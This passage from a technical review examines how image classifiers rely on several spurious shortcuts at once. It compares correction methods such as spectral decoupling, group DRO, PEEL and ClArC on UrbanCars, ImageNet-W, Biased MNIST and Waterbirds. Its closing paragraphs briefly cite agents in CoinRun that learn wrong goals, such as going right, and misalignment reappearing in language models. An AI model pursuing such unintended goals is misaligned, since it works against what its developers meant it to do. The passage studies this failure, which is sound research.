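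Li and colleagues propose the Last Layer Ensemble, which trains several output layers on one shared set of features. Each layer is trained on images altered in a different way, such as by swapping backgrounds. Another small classifier estimates which alteration a test image most resembles and weights the layers' answers accordingly. The method needs no shortcut labels for individual images, but someone must know which kinds of shortcut exist and how to alter them.

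### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the validation images of cartons do. The researchers overlaid a similar watermark on every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W. A standard ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average drop across a range of models was 10.7 points. The networks also recognised more of the actual cartons when the watermark was present.

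The evidence for displacement is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. Training on images with altered textures reduced the accuracy loss on stylised images from 69.4 to 64.0 points. However, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 for standard training. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference corresponds to three images. Many of the other increases are below 10% of the original gap. Spectral decoupling changed none of the gaps by more than 0.7 points, but it could affect only the last layer because Li and colleagues froze the rest of the network.

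Pretraining on more data produced a larger trade-off. One vision transformer was pretrained on 3.6 billion images, and then only a new output layer was trained on ImageNet. It lost 19.8 points on artistic renditions of objects, while a transformer trained on ImageNet alone lost 50.4. But when backgrounds changed, the pretrained transformer lost 10.4 points, compared with 5.4 for the one trained on ImageNet alone.

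### Seven shortcuts at once

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) used more shortcuts in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*. Their Biased MNIST dataset places a handwritten digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid. Seven other attributes predict the digit, including its colour, its position, the background colour, the texture and the shapes in the other cells. Each attribute takes the value associated with the digit in 70% of the training images and 10% of the test images, the rate expected by chance.

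The comparison includes spectral decoupling and six other methods. Shrestha and colleagues used the same network for every method on a given dataset, and chose the settings by validation accuracy, averaged equally over groups.

| Accuracy averaged over groups (Shrestha and colleagues) | CelebA hair colour | Biased MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.3% | 42.0% |
| Spectral decoupling | 88.6% | 41.3% |
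| Two networks (Nam and colleagues) | 77.8% | 56.6% |
| Group DRO | 88.5% | 27.2% |
| Reweighting by group size | 87.4% | 30.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 79.8% | 38.7% |

Spectral decoupling had the best score on CelebA, where gender is the one known shortcut, but did not help when there were seven shortcuts. The two-network method helped with seven but did not have the best score on CelebA. A method's success with one shortcut therefore seems to be a poor predictor of its success with several.

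For group DRO and the other methods that need labels, the table averages runs that each labelled a different attribute. For each attribute, Shrestha and colleagues then compared accuracy on images that had its usual value with accuracy on the rest. With group DRO and group reweighting, the difference was small for the labelled attribute and large for the others. This shows that the networks still relied on the unlabelled shortcuts, but not that they relied on them more than before. Labelling more attributes did not solve the problem, and group DRO became less accurate as labels were added. Seven attributes with ten values each define at least ten million groups, far more than there are images, so most groups have no examples to reweight.

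The networks barely used the digit's position. Shrestha and colleagues suspected that the convolutional architecture could not easily represent it, so they added layers that supply the coordinates. The accuracy differences for position rose from 2.2–8.7 points to 11.1–25.6 points. Changing the architecture can therefore make networks rely on a shortcut in the data that they had barely used before.

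### Why removing one shortcut can expose another

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, turns the pattern on UrbanCars into a theorem. The theory covers methods that edit training images, for instance by replacing backgrounds at random, so that a shortcut no longer predicts the label. It calls such a shortcut covered. Suppose that the core feature points to the right label with probability $p$ in training and shortcut $j$ does so with probability $\rho_j$, independently of one another given the label. Logistic regression then assigns them the strengths

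$$s_c=\log\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad s_j=\log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j},$$

and a covered shortcut gets no weight. Let $U$ be the set of uncovered shortcuts. For a test example, let $d_j$ be −1 if shortcut $j$ misleads and +1 if it does not. When the core feature is right, the model is correct exactly when

$$M=s_c+\sum_{j\in U}d_j\,s_j>0.$$

In one of the paper's examples, $p$ is 0.8 and three shortcuts have probabilities of 0.95, 0.88 and 0.60. The core feature has a strength of 1.39, and the shortcuts have strengths of 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41. When only the second shortcut misleads, $M$ is about 2.7 because the first shortcut outweighs it. Covering the first shortcut lowers $M$ to about −0.2, so the model gets these examples wrong. However, $M$ in the worst case, where all three shortcuts mislead, rises from −4.0 to −1.0. Covering the second shortcut as well raises it to about 1.0, so the model classifies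 every group correctly even though the third shortcut remains.

In this model, covering another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy on particular groups. Not every shortcut needs to be covered if the core feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts together. The theory assumes that the model is linear and that every training example is edited. Alavi tested it on neural networks that had to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs with four planted shortcuts, such as a coloured tint or a border. Each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time.

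Covering all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy from 0.0% under standard training to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. When Alavi covered a shortcut that pointed to the right answer and left a misleading one uncovered, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. The theory predicted the direction of 97.6% of the statistically significant changes. It also predicted no loss in groups where the only misleading shortcuts were covered, but accuracy there fell by 8.5 points. The network often misjudged the animal itself, and the shortcuts had been giving it the right answer on some of those images.

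With eight planted shortcuts, covering four gave no protection against the rest, and accuracy fell by 42.4 points on groups where only uncovered shortcuts were misleading. The effect was milder on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Covering both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

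These experiments plant shortcuts that are independent of one another given the label, but natural shortcuts may interact in other ways. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing transformers' reliance on several shortcuts, suggests that a weak shortcut can make a model rely less on a strong one, but says the effect of such interactions is unknown.

### Finding several shortcuts and editing them

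Alavi's remedy, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), searches for shortcuts until it finds no more that affect the network.

1. It starts with a list of possible edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. It applies each edit to held-out images and measures how far the network's logits move, compared with harmless edits such as a horizontal flip.
3. It checks a sample of edits of each influential type and discards the type if too many have changed the object itself.
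4. It retrains the network on images with the remaining edits and repeats the search.

Measuring logits detects redundant shortcuts better than counting changed predictions. With eight shortcuts, altering one rarely changed a prediction because the others still supported it. A search based only on changed predictions found nothing in three of five runs, while PEEL found all eight shortcuts.

On UrbanCars, PEEL raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%. The accuracy gaps were −0.5 points for misleading backgrounds, −2.1 for misleading objects and +0.5 for both, so neither shortcut had replaced the other. However, Alavi supplied exact edits, made using the separate layers that formed the images. Another version of PEEL identifies possible shortcuts by comparing captions of images that are difficult for the network with captions of those it classifies confidently. It also reached 94.1%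 with the same exact edits.

The results were worse when a generative model had to make the edits, with worst-group accuracy of 72.0% on UrbanCars and 42.8% on CelebA. Standard training did slightly better on CelebA, at 44.8%. Only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. PEEL can often identify a shortcut, but it cannot yet remove it reliably.

Edits that damage the core feature are a further risk. On Waterbirds with the watermark, Alavi covered only the background and swapped in a bird of the other class, without changing the label, in 5% of the edited images. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The theory explains why partial coverage is fragile here. If a fraction $\delta$ of edits reverses the core feature, all groups in the linear model remain correct only while

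$$\delta<\frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1},$$

where $R$ is the combined strength of the uncovered shortcuts and $\sigma(R)=1/(1+e^{-R})$. In the three-shortcut example, the limit is one third with the weakest shortcut uncovered and one half with all three covered. These limits assume equally common classes. On Waterbirds, Alavi's advance predictions of 10% and 50% were too high, and a correction for the rarer class, made after seeing the results, reduced them to 3% and 21%.

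### When a penalty favours the shortcut

Reliance can also move from a core feature to a shortcut. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies penalties on the weights of a linear model. The model's inputs are features known to matter, relevant features nobody has identified, and shortcuts. The penalties apply mainly to the last two, which the researcher cannot tell apart.

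Suppose the label is $u_1+u_2$, where the two features are independent and have variance 1, and a shortcut equals $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$ in training. A model can fit the label with a weight of 1 on each of $u_1$ and $u_2$ or a weight of $\sqrt2$ on the shortcut. An L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, is 2 for the first solution and about 1.41 for the second, so it favours the shortcut. An L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, is lowest when the shortcut supplies half of the prediction and the two features supply the other half.

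The experiments by Hong and colleagues are consistent with this. In a linear model, all the penalties worked when the shortcut was correlated only with known relevant features. When it was correlated with relevant features that had not been identified, L1 put all the weight on the shortcut, and L2 divided the weight between the shortcut and those features. In a small neural network, the penalties failed even in the first case. On MultiNLI sentence pairs, penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on negation words also reduced accuracy.

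An L2 penalty can increase the weight on a shortcut, although Hong and colleagues state that it never does. If the label equals a relevant feature whose correlation with the shortcut is 0.8, ordinary least squares gives the shortcut no weight, but adding an L2 penalty of strength 0.1 gives it a weight of 0.14. Bombari and Mondelli's theorem describes the same kind of shift.

In the linear experiments on synthetic data, one penalty worked in every case. It penalises each feature in inverse proportion to its estimated causal effect on the label. In those experiments, Hong and colleagues set the effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for every other feature, so they specified in advance which feature to suppress. These experiments don't directly test spectral decoupling, which penalises logits rather than weights.

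### Comparisons under equal conditions

Differences in networks, data and tuning can easily obscure how well a correction works. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, applied five corrections to identical biased networks. They used two versions each of four datasets, plus a dataset of ovarian follicles. Each of the eight versions had only 1,000 training and validation images, with 8 training images and 2 validation images in the rarest groups.

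Two corrections were group DRO and retraining the last layer on balanced data. Two others, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, first find the direction $v$ in a layer's activity $a$ that represents a labelled shortcut. P-ClArC projects it out, while RR-ClArC adds the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v\right)^2$$

to the classification loss. This resembles the gradient penalties for ensembles, with a known shortcut direction in place of another model's gradient. The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), alters images until the network changes its answer. If an expert judges that the true class has not changed, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.

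Averaged over the nine datasets, the results for accuracy across groups are as follows.

| Correction (Delzer and Bender) | Mean group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.7% |
| Last layer retrained | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% |
| CFKD | 84.1% |

The methods started from the same network and original data, but they did not all receive the same additional information. CFKD's expert was a network trained on unbiased data, and Bender had helped to develop CFKD. Last-layer retraining had only 32 images on eight of the datasets. A group with two validation images can only have a validation accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes it hard to choose settings. On one version of Camelyon17, CFKD left mean group accuracy unchanged at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Each dataset has a single labelled shortcut, so Delzer and Bender's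 ranking does not show whether reliance moves to another shortcut.

Baselines matter just as much when comparing gains between papers. On Biased Activity Recognition (BAR), the feature sieve scored 65.8% against 35.3% for standard training, or 72.1% against 51.9%, depending on the validation images. On the pretrained features that Teney and colleagues used, the average model with the gradient penalty scored 64.4%, against 62.0% for standard training. The gains of 30.5, 20.2 and 2.4 points differ mostly because of the baselines, as the final scores are within 8 points of one another.

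The same problem affects UrbanCars. Alavi's standard network had gaps of −8.3, −10.1 and −61.4 points, smaller than those of Li and colleagues. When both shortcuts were misleading, last-layer retraining with labels for both left a gap of −45.2 points in Li and colleagues' comparison but only −3.6 in Alavi's, a difference large enough to change whether the method seems to work. Alavi retrained the layer on balanced validation images, whereas Li and colleagues appear to have used training images, in which the rarest groups are tiny.

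### Which methods have faced several shortcuts

Spectral decoupling is the most broadly tested of the methods that target simplicity bias. It reduced reliance on one of two shortcuts in UrbanCars without increasing reliance on the other, and made almost no difference on Biased MNIST or ImageNet. The method did not fully correct shortcut reliance, but these results show little sign that it shifted reliance to another shortcut.

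The four-block collages test ensembles with gradient penalties on several shortcuts at once. The ensembles contained a suitable model for each test set, but the other models had mostly switched to a different block. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on the same collages with four heads. If it had only two heads on a dataset with two shortcuts, such as UrbanCars, one head could use the background and the other the object, so neither would use the car. Neither Lee and colleagues nor the developers of D-BAT reported testing such a case. Both methods can also learn to recognise which dataset an image comes from.

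Tiwari and Shenoy did not test the feature sieve on data that vary several shortcuts separately, and the experiments with OrthoP and Bonsai described earlier did not use such data either. The sieve might erase the shortcuts one after another, or it might erase the core feature before it reaches the last shortcut. In language models, Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that misalignment returned through features inside the network that their penalty did not cover. Yunis's retrained networks shifted from relying on whole digits to relying on finer strokes of the same digits before they used the photographs.

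Models trained with CMID seemed to rely little on either of the two shortcuts in Color+Patch MNIST, but Vasudeva and colleagues reversed both together, so the test does not measure reliance on each one separately. The UrbanCars results above conflict for last-layer retraining. There is no comparable evidence for the reconstruction penalty, prototype ensembles or sharpness-aware minimisation, and Barsbey and colleagues left tests of large learning rates with several shortcuts to future work.

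For agents, the corresponding test would vary several wrong goals separately. In CoinRun, levels would place the coin, the end wall and the right-hand edge independently of one another. Langosco and colleagues found that one part of their agent had learned to go right while another assigned value to the wall, so an agent that no longer pursued the first goal might still pursue the second. Neither the ACE experiment nor the minimax-regret maze experiment tested for this.
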